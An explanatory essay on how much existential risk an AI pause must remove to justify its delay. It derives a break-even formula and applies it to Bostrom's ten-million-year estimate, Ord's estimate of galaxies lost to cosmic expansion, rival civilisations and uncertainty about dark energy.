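# How much existential risk must an AI pause remove to be worth the delay?

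## Delay, risk and the break-even formula

An AI pause is a deliberate delay of more capable artificial intelligence, whether imposed by a single developer, a government or an international treaty. Supporters want time for research that would make advanced AI less likely to lead to disaster. A pause would also delay any benefits of advanced AI, such as better medicine or protection against other dangers. How large a cut in the risk of disaster would justify a one-year pause?

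Developers and their critics already face a version of this choice. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model (the first main stage of building it) by at least six weeks. His reason, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), was to gain time for better security and better alignment, the work of making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because the benefits of AI are so great. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded a day later in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommending a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible.

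### Existential risk in percentage points

Existential risk here means the probability of an existential catastrophe, an event that would either end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term existential risk in 2002. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) has a shorter definition, the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* compares the two.

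The definition of existential risk covers extinction and also a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers. In a comment on *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, the philosopher William MacAskill pointed out that a 20% existential risk does not entail an 80% chance of survival, because people can live through an existential catastrophe. Humanity would have an 80% chance of keeping its full potential, but the chance that someone survives may well be higher.

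The running example uses that 20% as the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe if there is no pause. The figure is round to keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody has measured the true probability.

A fall in risk from 20% to 19% is an absolute reduction of one percentage point and a relative reduction of 5%. Safety work that halves a 20% risk removes ten points, while work that halves a 1% risk removes half a point. The case for a delay depends on the absolute reduction, because each point removed raises the chance of reaching a good future by one point.

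### Expected value, and whose welfare enters it

Expected value is the usual common measure for weighing a better chance of a good outcome against a later arrival. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, an 80% chance of something worth 100 and a 20% chance of nothing have a combined expected value of 80.

The value depends on whose welfare is counted, so the same formula takes different numbers on different views. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) distinguishes an impersonal from a person-affecting perspective. The impersonal view counts the welfare of everyone who might ever live, including people whose existence depends on present choices. The person-affecting view, as the term is used here, counts only the interests of people who already exist. An existential catastrophe looks far worse on the impersonal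 view because it eliminates a future that could hold many more people than are alive today. Ordinary mortality carries much more weight on the person-affecting view, since people who die during a pause get none of the benefits that follow it.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability of an AI catastrophe if there is no pause, and V the value of the future if no catastrophe happens. Suppose that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value. The expected value of going ahead without a pause is then

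(1 − p)V

Now let the world pause for T years, and let the pause cut the risk by Δ. The chance of a good future rises to 1 − p + Δ. The good future is also worth somewhat less, because it starts late. Let λ, the annual loss rate, stand for the fraction of a good future's value that one year of delay destroys. After T years a fraction 1 − λT remains, and the expected value with the pause is

(1 − p + Δ)(1 − λT)V

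The pause pays if this is larger than (1 − p)V. V appears on both sides and cancels, which is convenient, because nobody needs to know how valuable the future is in absolute terms. Rearranging gives

Δ > (1 − p)λT / (1 − λT)

For short delays λT is small, the denominator is close to 1, and the condition becomes approximately

Δ > (1 − p)λT

The right-hand side is the break-even threshold, the smallest cut in existential risk that justifies the pause. It contains the factor 1 − p because delay does harm only if there is a good future to postpone. A pessimist about AI should therefore require a smaller cut in risk to support a pause. The threshold at a risk of 80% is a quarter of the threshold at 20%.

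If p = 20% and λ is 1% a year, an arbitrary figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, a one-year pause must remove at least 0.8 × 1%, or 0.8 percentage points, of risk. That would lower the risk from 20% to 19.2%, a relative reduction of 4%. Each point of risk removed therefore justifies up to a year and a quarter of delay, and a six-week delay would need to remove about a tenth of a point. The approximation is less accurate for long pauses. A ten-year pause requires a reduction of 8 points by the short formula and 8.9 by the exact one.

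The initial risk also limits how long a pause can be worthwhile. Even a pause that removed all of the risk would be worthwhile only if λT were smaller than p. With the numbers above, no pause longer than 20 years would be worthwhile, however successful its safety research. If the initial risk were 1%, even a one-year pause could at best break even.

### What goes into the loss rate

The formula depends heavily on the loss rate λ, whose size is less intuitive than that of the other terms. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the future as a curve of value per year against time, so that V is the area under the curve. A one-year delay slides the curve a year to the right. Suppose that an outside event, such as the sun burning out, fixes the date on which the curve ends. The delay then adds one year at today's level of value and cuts off one year at the final level. The loss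 is the final level minus today's level, and λ is that loss divided by V.

The absolute loss from a year's delay is the same for any two futures that reach the same final level, however long they last. But V is about a thousand times larger for a future of a billion years than for one of a million years, so λ is about a thousand times smaller. The gain from removing a point of risk grows in proportion to V. This is the main reason people who expect a very long future, and count everyone in it, tend to accept long delays for small gains in safety.

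Ord also considers an end date that depends on humanity's own activities, so that a delay pushes it back too. The delay then only adds a year at today's level, and if life today is worth having, λ is slightly negative. On Ord's simplest model, such a pause needs no safety benefit to be worthwhile. This result is fragile, as Ord says of the matching result for speeding up progress, because it changes if the extra year brings risks of its own.

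None of this determines λ on the person-affecting view, where V includes only the lives of people now alive. Some of those people die every year, so the fraction of V lost to a year's delay may not be tiny.

### When to stop waiting

A threshold for a whole pause can tell a government whether the pause is better than none. It cannot tell the government how long the pause should last. For that, the formula has to apply to one further year at a time. If p now stands for the risk that remains at some point during the pause, another year of waiting is worth it as long as the risk falls in that year by more than

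(1 − p)λ

The yearly risk reduction needed to justify further delay rises as the pause lowers the risk, because the benefits being postponed become more likely to arrive. In the running example, it starts at 0.8 percentage points and would reach 0.88 points once the risk was down to 12%.

The two tests can give different results because safety research is likely to yield less as it goes on. Bostrom expects the gains to be concentrated at the start of a pause that begins once developers have a system ready to become artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities. Researchers could then study the real system instead of its forerunners. He supposes that progress would be very rapid for a few weeks or months, fast for perhaps a year, moderate for several years, and then slight for a long time.

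Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first year of a pause removes four points of risk and that each later year removes half as much as the one before. With p = 20% and λ = 1% as before, the results are these:

| Length of pause | Risk at launch | Cut in the final year | Expected value, as a share of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | – | 80.0% |
| 1 year | 16% | 4 points | 83.2% |
| 2 years | 14% | 2 points | 84.3% |
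| 3 years | 13% | 1 point | 84.4% |
| 4 years | 12.5% | 0.5 points | 84.0% |
| 5 years | 12.25% | 0.25 points | 83.4% |

A five-year pause removes 7.75 points of risk, or 1.55 a year, nearly twice the average it needs to break even. It is clearly better than no pause but worse than a three-year pause, because the fourth and fifth years remove too little risk to justify the added delay. A nine-year pause is still slightly better than launching at once, but a ten-year pause is not. So a long pause can be better than none and still be too long, and showing that its last year isn't worth the delay doesn't show that there should be no pause.

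The yearly test can mislead when research takes time to produce results. The first year of delay may fail the test while the second passes easily, so a planner who stopped at the first failing year would miss the gain. The planner therefore needs to consider how the risk is expected to change over the whole delay.

The economist Li Gan (2026) applies this kind of marginal reasoning month by month in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The paper models an 18-month stretch of development, from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outdoes top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. A month of pause adds safety knowledge that protects against every later model, but it also exposes the world to the existing model for another month. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development runs at full speed. If safety research keeps its usual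 share of computing power, a month's pause at the very start lowers that chance by about three percentage points. The benefit shrinks as development proceeds, and a pause that begins after about month 16 makes catastrophe more likely, because the existing model is by then dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to protect. Gan separately reports the services that customers lose because of a pause, without converting them into risk. Counting those losses too, through a positive λ, would make the last month in which a pause is worthwhile come earlier.

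### Simplifications and disputed numbers

The formula assigns zero value to the outcome of every existential catastrophe. If a catastrophe would leave some value, preventing it gains less, so a pause must remove more risk to be worthwhile. The formula also assumes that a one-year pause delays the benefits by one year, but the actual delay may be shorter or longer. Anthropic's other research continued during its six-week delay, for example. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. If the benefits are delayed by a similar amount, the threshold falls accordingly. Conversely, Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become permanent. T should therefore be the delay that a pause actually causes, whatever its official length.

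Anyone can make these repairs to the formula. Most of the disagreement about pausing is over its two inputs, Δ and λ.

Amodei holds that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, and rejects the view that the chance of disaster is fixed, like a roll of cosmic dice. If the chance were fixed, Δ would be zero and no pause with a positive λ could be worth the delay. People who agree that the risk can change still disagree about how long that takes. Lifland argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence.

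In Gan's scenario, which draws on the AI Futures Project's judgments, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, so Δ is 35 points. With λ at 1%, the threshold when the risk is this high is only about a quarter of a point, and Δ is well over a hundred times that. This result is uncertain because it depends on how productive safety research is, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much danger such research averts. If the research achieves nothing, the same pause only prolongs exposure to existing models, and Δ is negative. Bostrom lists other ways Δ could be negative. For example, a pause could drive development towards less scrupulous actors, or hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances abruptly when it ends.

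The dispute over λ is more about which losses from delay to count. Candidates include distant galaxies that move out of reach, longer exposure to other catastrophes, and the deaths of people now alive who might have been saved. If λ is small enough, almost any reduction in risk justifies almost any delay, which is how Bostrom could conclude in 2003 that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

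## Bostrom's ten-million-year estimate

The claim comes from *Astronomical Waste*, a short paper Bostrom published in the philosophy journal *Utilitas* in 2003. It is about the value lost by delaying technological development, especially space colonisation. The argument applies to an AI pause to the extent that the pause delays colonisation.

Bostrom estimates how many lives the unused energy of stars could support. He assumes there are roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. A planet-sized computer built with advanced nanotechnology and powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷ operations a second. If simulated people can have experiences like ours, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ of them at a time. Each would live for about a century, so a century's delay forgoes 10³⁸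 lives, which Bostrom puts at about 10²⁹ lives per second.

A second estimate counts only biological humans. If an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster would hold 10²³ at a time, and every second of delay would lose over 10¹³ potential lives, more than a thousand times Earth's present population.

The loss in this calculation is people who never come to exist, rather than deaths, which is why it counts on the impersonal view. Bostrom sets out but rejects the argument that a utilitarian who wants to maximise total wellbeing should therefore favour speed. The argument seems overwhelming because, on these numbers, bringing colonisation forward by one second would do more good than saving everyone now alive.

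### From speed to safety

An existential catastrophe could stop humanity from ever colonising space, which would forfeit all the lives that the stars could support. A delay forfeits only the lives that would have fitted into it. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone could realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades, so even a loss of 10²⁹ lives per second is a tiny share of what is at stake. Bostrom therefore estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

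The paper doesn't fully derive this figure, but we can reproduce it by assuming that a colonised supercluster yields value at a steady rate for a billion years and that the end date is fixed.

| | Simulated people | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in a billion-year future | 10⁴⁵ | 10³⁰ |
| Lives lost through one year of delay | 10³⁶ | 10²¹ |
| Lives gained, on average, by removing one point of risk | 10⁴³ | 10²⁸ |
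| Years of delay that cost as much as one point | 10 million | 10 million |

The two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵ but lead to the same answer, so doubts about nanotechnology or simulated minds don't change the ten-million-year figure. The figure depends only on how long the future lasts and how its value is spread over time, because a year's delay loses one billionth of a billion-year future however many people live in it.

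In the break-even formula, λ is one billionth, so at the running example's 20% risk, removing one percentage point of risk justifies a delay of 12.5 million years. This is higher than ten million because of the factor 1 − p. Ord uses the same percentages to value a cut in risk. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, a gain of 1.25%, and 1.25% of a billion years is 12.5 million. (The exact formula gives 12.3 million.) Ten million is the right answer when the initial risk is one percentage point and all of it is removed.

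### How long the future lasts

Bostrom's "over" ten million allows for a future longer than a billion years. Ord notes that the Earth should remain habitable for roughly a billion more years, and that descendants who moved to other stars could last at least a thousand times longer. But a typical species survives for only about a million years. The exchange rate, meaning the delay that one point of risk justifies, changes in direct proportion to the length of the future:

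| Length of the future | Cut in risk that justifies a one-year pause | Delay that one point justifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.08 points | 12.5 years |
| 1 million years | 0.00008 points | 12,500 years |
| 1 billion years | 0.00000008 points | 12.5 million years |
| 1 trillion years | 0.00000000008 points | 12.5 billion years |

These figures assume a 20% initial risk and a steady flow of value. If the future lasts a million years, Bostrom's estimate becomes a thousand times smaller, but the conclusion hardly changes for any pause a government might consider. Ord estimates that in that case, speeding up progress by a year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival, and the improvement in survival seems much easier to achieve.

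Since nobody knows how long the future will be, the calculation uses an average length weighted by probability. If there is a 1% chance of a billion years and a 99% chance of a million, the average is about 11 million years, and removing one percentage point of risk justifies a delay of about 137,000 years. Someone who thinks a billion-year future is improbable therefore still gets a very large number, but over nine-tenths of it comes from that future.

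### How quickly value reaches its full scale

The steady flow of value is a simplification, since colonising a supercluster takes time. If value grows over time and the end date is fixed, a year's delay removes a year at the final, above-average level, which is more than a billionth of the total. If value grew in a straight line for the whole billion years, the delay justified by a one-point reduction in risk would fall by half, to 6.25 million years. Ord suggests that growth might be cubic, because a civilisation expanding in all directions gains resources in proportion to the volume it occupies. Cubic growth until the end would reduce the justified delay to 3.1 million years.

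Exponential growth is the exception. If value grew by 1% a year until the end, a year's delay would reduce the value of every later year by about 1%, and λ would be 1% however long the future lasted. Removing one percentage point of risk would then justify only a year and a quarter of delay. This would overturn Bostrom's conclusion, but the growth it requires looks physically impossible, since value would multiply more than 10⁴³-fold in the first ten thousand years. Ord also doubts that value can keep growing exponentially over very long periods, despite the economic growth of recent centuries.

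### Fixed and shifting end dates

So far, the start date has moved while the end date has stayed fixed. A fixed end date fits Bostrom's case because stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses it. As Ord reads him, Bostrom compares different dates for humanity's rise to full scale, while the timing of the long decline, as the stars run down, does not change. A one-year delay therefore removes one year at the peak.

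In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Ord distinguishes endings whose timing depends on the pace of progress from those whose timing does not. The death of the sun, a supervolcano or an asteroid would come at the same time however fast humanity developed. But a civilisation might also end because it used up its resources, collapsed under accumulated bureaucracy, or discovered a technology that destroyed it soon afterwards. Faster progress would bring these endings forward, and a delay would postpone them.

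If the end shifts by as much as the start, the loss rate λ is zero or slightly negative, and the calculation sets no upper limit on the delay that a one-point reduction in risk can justify. Ord compares speeding up progress in this case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

Ord doesn't try to settle which kind of ending is more likely. If both were equally likely and the futures were equally long, the expected loss from delay would halve, and the running example's figure would double to 25 million years. Uncertainty about the end date therefore makes Bostrom's estimate too low, if anything. In an intermediate case, a civilisation lives off a stock of matter and energy that it can save for later, so delay would lose only the part of the stock that disappears in the meantime, such as galaxies that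 move out of reach.

### Adding up value

Bostrom addresses the argument to utilitarians who add up wellbeing across everyone who will ever live, but the exchange rate doesn't depend on that view. If the value of a year depended on people's average wellbeing and not on how many people there were, a steady billion-year future would still lose at most about a billionth of its value for each year of delay. It might lose less, because today's average would no longer be negligible compared with the final one. If future lives were twice as good as today's, each year of delay would lose only half the value of a year at the final level, so a given reduction in risk would justify twice as long a delay.

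The calculation assumes that value adds up over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), also from Forethought, discusses moral views on which total value has an upper limit. If a much shorter future would come close to that limit, losing a few million years would reduce total value very little, while extinction would still eliminate nearly all of it, so the tolerable delay would be even longer. But on a view that judges history by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, a longer future isn't automatically better, and the derivation fails.

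The estimate depends more on two other premises. The first is that a life counts equally whenever it is lived, because any constant yearly discount would reduce the value of the distant future to almost nothing. The second is that potential people count at all. The 2003 paper has a separate argument for utilitarians who hold a person-affecting view, under which nearly all the lives in these tables don't count.

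### Would a ten-million-year pause be right?

Taken literally, the estimate seems to imply that we should wait ten million years for AI if this would lower existential risk from 20% to 19%. Most people would reject that, including many who worry about AI. Bostrom made a similar claim in 2013, that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who objects strongly to rushing towards superintelligence, recalls in *Full speed ahead!* that in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons* he expressed extreme unease that politicians might take this claim literally as a guide to policy.

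Defenders can reply that Bostrom used the 2003 figure to compare magnitudes, not to propose a ten-million-year pause. He says that realistic delays last years or decades, and by his estimate such delays matter far less than a percentage point of risk. A ten-million-year pause would also break the assumptions behind the figure. If other dangers carried a yearly risk of only one in a million, humanity's chance of surviving the wait would be about one in 22,000.

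This reply disposes of the ten-million-year pause, but the same arithmetic applies to short ones. With a billion-year future and a 20% risk, a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one millionth of a percentage point. Someone who finds that absurd has to reject one of the premises, as Barnett (2026) does in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the chance of human extinction by ten points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because Barnett estimates that faster medical progress might have saved nearly a billion of the people who would die in that decade. The longest delay Barnett would accept per point therefore lies somewhere between a tenth of a year and ten years, at least a million times shorter than in the running example.

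A billion deaths can't explain this gap within Bostrom's framework, where reducing risk by one percentage point is worth 10²⁸ lives even on the biological estimate. Barnett mainly objects that the framework fits asteroids but not AI. An asteroid could leave a planet without intelligent life, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive, build a civilisation and perhaps colonise space. The eight billion deaths would be a terrible loss, but the much larger future would still happen, with AIs living in it.

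The better the AI civilisation would be, the more this objection lowers the figure. If it would realise 99% of the value of a human future, removing a percentage point of extinction risk would gain only a hundredth as much, but would still justify a delay of about 100,000 years. The figure would fall to ten years per point only if the two futures were equal in expected value to within about one part in a million. Bostrom has raised the opposite possibility, that a technologically advanced society might contain no conscious beings, and so nobody who benefits from it. Barnett thinks this worry rests on a confusion about consciousness.

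But Barnett also has an argument that doesn't require the two futures to be equally good. Barnett argues that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, so a supporter of delay would have to show that it changes the far future permanently and in a known direction. Someone with no idea which civilisation would be better might treat their expected values as equal, leaving only the effects on people alive today to weigh. The argument's weakness is that this ignorance has to be complete. Even a slight reason to expect more from a future that humans survive to shape would make a very long delay tolerable again, because the stakes are so large. Critics of the argument see this sensitivity as a reason to distrust it.

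### The step to "minimize existential risk"

Bostrom concludes from the comparison that, for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", and that the instruction to maximise expected utility simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!"

Bostrom says that even the slightest effect on the probability of colonisation outweighs any effect on its timing. His ten-million-year estimate nearly justifies that claim for the choice between speed and safety. In the running example, the effect has to exceed about 0.8 billionths per year of delay, and almost any policy with a noticeable effect on risk would pass that test. The argument doesn't by itself favour a pause, because it would also rule out one that raised existential risk by a thousandth of a point, perhaps by handing the lead to a less careful developer. When delay matters this little,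 the choice depends on whether a pause makes the world safer or more dangerous.

The number does not show that reducing risk is better than every other way of improving the future. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, accepts that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important but points out that many kinds of action might affect it. In Ord's mathematics, a change that made every future moment 1.25% better would be worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, and its value would grow with the length of the future in the same way. It is hard to find such a change that wouldn't have come about later anyway, but preventing extinction easily meets this condition because extinction is irreversible.

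*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which Bostrom's maxim leads to the worse choice. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century, and a strong world government would eliminate it. The government would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Creating the government minimises existential risk, but it lowers the expected value of the future from 99% to 95% of what it would be with neither the risk nor the government.

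To rule out such cases, the maxim needs a further premise, which *Beyond Existential Risk* calls Dichotomy. It holds that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or close to one very high value, and that no one can move it in between. People could then help only by making the good outcome more likely. Bostrom has offered some support for this premise by suggesting that sufficiently good civilisations might all approach the best path over time. On this view, a civilisation that achieved 1% of what was possible would eventually achieve 90% or more.

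This convergence is hard to count on. An immortal dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of a change of heart. Different groups might also divide the resources of space, and if some used their share well and others badly, the future would have middling value. An upper limit on value would support Dichotomy better, since a very good but modest future might already come close to the limit. But anyone unsure whether such a limit exists has to allow for futures in which humanity survives but falls far short of the best outcome.

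For a pause, the missing premise matters more than the ten-million-year figure. In the running example, a pause that removed one percentage point of existential risk would stop being worthwhile if it also made the whole future about 1.2% worse, for instance by leaving behind a permanent, oppressive system of control. A pause could also improve the future without lowering existential risk at all. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests international agreements or limits on computing power as ways to gain time for deliberation before AI makes some decisions irreversible. If the extra time led to institutions that made every later year 0.001% better, the improvement would outweigh a delay of almost ten thousand years.

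## If delay costs only the most distant galaxies

Bostrom's ten-million-year estimate assumes that value is produced evenly over a billion years, so a year's delay loses a billionth of it. The loss is smaller if a civilisation relies mainly on stored matter, because delay then loses only the galaxies that move permanently out of reach. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates that the part of the universe within our reach shrinks by about one part in five billion a year. On the impersonal view, reducing a 20% risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would then justify a delay of roughly 60 million years.

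### Why galaxies move out of reach

Space is expanding. Gravity holds together small groups of galaxies, such as the Local Group of 55 galaxies that includes the Milky Way, but the distances between groups keep growing. In the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, the expansion is speeding up because of dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space and doesn't thin out as space grows. In the long run, the distances between groups double about every 12 billion years.

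This acceleration limits how far anything can travel, even with unlimited time. On a map that stretches along with space, each galaxy stays at the same point, but light covers less of the map each year because its speed stays the same. Once distances double every 12 billion years, light covers half as much of the map in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before. The series 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never adds up to more than 2, so light can never cover more than twice what it covers in the first of those periods. Nothing travels faster than light, so galaxies beyond that limit are permanently out of reach.

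Ord puts the limit for light leaving Earth today at galaxies that are now 16.5 billion light years away. The region within that limit is the reachable universe, which Ord calls the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can observe. Some of these galaxies are already receding from us faster than light, but light we send today can still reach them because the expansion of space carries it along too.

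Light that leaves a year later ends up about one light year short, measured in today's distances, because it misses the first year of travel, when space has expanded least. It arrives later everywhere, but it fails to reach only the galaxies in a thin outer shell. Even light leaving today would take about 400 billion years to reach that shell, while it would reach half of all reachable galaxies within 30 billion years.

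### How much a year's delay loses

Galaxies fill space fairly evenly at this scale, so the share of galaxies lost is about the same as the share of volume lost. A sphere of radius R has a volume of 4/3 πR³, and a shell one light year thick at its surface has a volume of about 4πR². The share lost in a year is therefore

4πR² / (4/3 πR³) = 3/R

With R at 16.5 billion light years, this is one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in five billion. In the break-even formula, λ is then 0.0000000002, and a one-year pause must remove at least

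0.8 × 0.0000000002 = 0.00000000016

of risk, or 0.000000016 percentage points. Removing a full point justifies a delay of about 62 million years. Ord states the condition in relative terms: a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of surviving until departure by one part in five billion. With an 80% chance of survival to begin with, the two conditions are the same.

Delay loses about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars a second. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) considers whether a loss this large should push humanity towards "a grand strategy of haste" and concludes that it should not, because what matters is the share of the total that is lost. A catastrophe would lose all 20 billion galaxies, so removing one percentage point of risk saves 200 million on average. Delay would take tens of millions of years to lose that many.

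The relative loss also stays nearly constant. Each later year of delay loses a thinner shell on the map, but the sphere itself has shrunk in proportion. There is therefore no approaching deadline after which haste becomes much more valuable. Ord's estimates for very long delays give these thresholds in the running example:

| Length of delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Cut in risk needed |
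|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.016 points |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 0.16 points |
| 100 million years | 2% | 1.6 points |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 20 points |
| 10 billion years | 80% | More than the whole risk |

The longest delay that could break even is thus about a billion years, and it would have to remove the entire 20% risk. After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group would remain within reach. Gravity holds the Local Group together, so a civilisation that never intended to leave it would lose no galaxies through delay.

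### Stored matter and burning stars

Ord's loss rate is a fifth of the one behind Bostrom's estimate, but the two rates measure different physical losses. Bostrom counts the starlight that shines before anyone arrives to use it, and only within the Virgo Supercluster, which is so close that expansion would put none of it out of reach for tens of billions of years. Ord's shell calculation ignores that starlight and counts only the galaxies that become permanently unreachable.

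Ignoring the starlight is reasonable if a civilisation can extract energy from matter in other ways. Ord notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, so a star that burns out before anyone arrives still has nearly all its mass. Matter spiralling into a black hole turns about 5.7% of its mass into light, at least 57 times as much per kilogram as stars produce. A civilisation that could collect this energy would lose very little by arriving a few million years later. But nobody knows whether such engineering is possible. If starlight is the only usable source of energy, the steady-flow model is closer to the truth.

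Waiting might even make the stored matter more valuable. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, and the universe cools as it expands. In about 500 billion years, the background radiation will be a trillion times colder than now, and the same energy might then support a trillion times as much computation. A civilisation with this plan would gather matter early and use it much later, so if it started late, it would lose the outer shell but no computing time. Ord treats the trillionfold gain as an upper bound, because it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably at such temperatures, and notes that other researchers have questioned the strategy.

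### When the time of arrival matters

Suppose instead that each settled place produces value at a steady rate, from its starlight or from the people living there, until a fixed end date. A year's delay then loses a year of value everywhere, including in the nearest galaxies.

The loss is easiest to calculate for a civilisation that expands at the speed of light through space that is not itself expanding. After R years, it reaches a radius of R light years. Its territory grows with the cube of time, and the total value it has produced grows with the fourth power. Starting a year late therefore reduces the total by a fraction of about 4/R, which matches Ord's approximation for this case. If R is 16.5 billion, each year of delay loses one part in 4.1 billion, and removing one percentage point of risk justifies a delay of about 52 million years.

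In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord notes that new territory might provide either a fixed stock of resources or a continuing stream of value. The formula 3/R applies to a stock and 4/R to a stream, but the choice of R matters more than the choice of formula. If the end date were only a billion years away, R would be a billion light years and one point would justify a delay of 3.1 million years. Bostrom's model gives the same figure for cubic growth, because with that end date the assumptions are the same.

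### Slower probes

No spacecraft will travel at the speed of light, but this hardly changes the loss rate. A probe that maintains a tenth of the speed of light can reach only a tenth as far, and a year's delay shortens its reach by a tenth of a light year. The proportion lost is still 3/R, where R is 16.5 billion, although the probe can reach only a thousandth as much matter. Ord finds that the proportional losses are similar for any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. Below about 2%, a probe's range is so short that the local arrangement of galaxies matters, and below about 0.2% it may be unable to leave the Milky Way.

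How much a civilisation can reach depends far more on how fast its probes travel than on when they leave. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that probes launched at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million galaxies, while probes launched at 80% could reach about 762 million. These figures include only bright galaxies and are for probes that slow down as space expands. If probes instead hold their speed, the number of galaxies within reach grows with the cube of that speed, so an increase of one part in 16.5 billion would make up for a year's delay.

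*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) considers a stricter test, in which the later probe must also arrive first. On a journey of a billion light years at close to light speed, a probe launched a year later passes if the wait makes it faster by about one part in a billion. An AI pause might not bring such a gain, since it would delay the advanced AI that might design the faster probes. But the comparison shows that even a small technical improvement could outweigh the galaxies lost in a year.

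Launching the probes would not take long by cosmic standards. Armstrong and Sandberg consider probes with a 30-gram payload containing a machine that builds copies of itself from local material when it arrives. In their most demanding scenario for these probes, sending them to every galaxy within range would use about six hours of the sun's energy output. Collecting that energy would first require a vast swarm of solar collectors, which they estimate automated machinery could build from the planet Mercury in about 31 years. If they are right, the departure date would depend mainly on when the technology became available.

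### Rival civilisations

The shell calculation assumes that nobody else claims the galaxies first. If other civilisations are also expanding, a delay could let them claim nearer galaxies that would otherwise have stayed within our reach for billions of years.

Suppose that civilisations arise at an average distance of D light years from one another, expand at a fraction f of the speed of light, and permanently hold whatever they reach first. Two neighbours that start at the same time meet halfway, at a distance of D/2. If one starts a year late, the meeting point moves f/2 light years closer to it. Its territory is roughly a sphere of radius D/2, so it loses a share of

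3 × (f/2) / (D/2) = 3f/D

Ord uses the same formula for a rough estimate. If civilisations lie a billion light years apart and expand at nearly the speed of light, a year's delay loses about one part in 300 million. Removing one percentage point of risk then justifies a delay of only about four million years. Slower expansion reduces this loss, because a year's head start covers less of the same distance between civilisations.

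The assumption that territory is permanent has some support. Sandberg argues that an advanced civilisation could destroy its own resources before an invader took them. The invader would then have used resources on the attack and gained none, so a civilisation that only wanted more resources would have little reason to attack.

Rival civilisations would have to be very close to change the decision about a pause. If they were about three million light years apart, the loss would reach one part in a million a year, and a one-year pause would still need to remove only 0.00008 points of risk. That distance is close to the typical spacing of galaxies, so the formula, which treats matter as evenly distributed, becomes unreliable. For the threshold to reach a hundredth of a point, the nearest rival would have to be about 24,000 light years away, inside our own galaxy.

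Ord thinks humanity is more likely to be alone in the reachable universe than to have rivals. If there are rivals, the impersonal view should count their welfare too. On that view, territory that humanity loses to them is a complete loss only if they would produce nothing of value there, and it is no loss if they would use it as well as humans would.

### If the expansion does not keep accelerating

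Ord's figure depends on the standard model of dark energy, which has come into more doubt since 2021. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, has produced evidence that dark energy changes over time. According to *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026), the newer DESI data favour a changing dark energy by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which other observations researchers combine with them. Recalibrating the supernova data narrows the range to between 3.1 and 3.3. Physicists usually require five standard deviations to claim a discovery.

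The implications for the far future are unclear. *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) reported in June that the acceleration continues. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reported in November that some new data hint at a remote possibility that the universe will eventually collapse. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) fitted a simple model in which dark energy has recently weakened, and found a 93.8% probability that the model's lowest energy level is negative. A negative level would eventually reverse the expansion and cause a collapse. The 93.8% figure depends on the model, the data and the starting assumptions, so it is not the overall probability that the universe will collapse.

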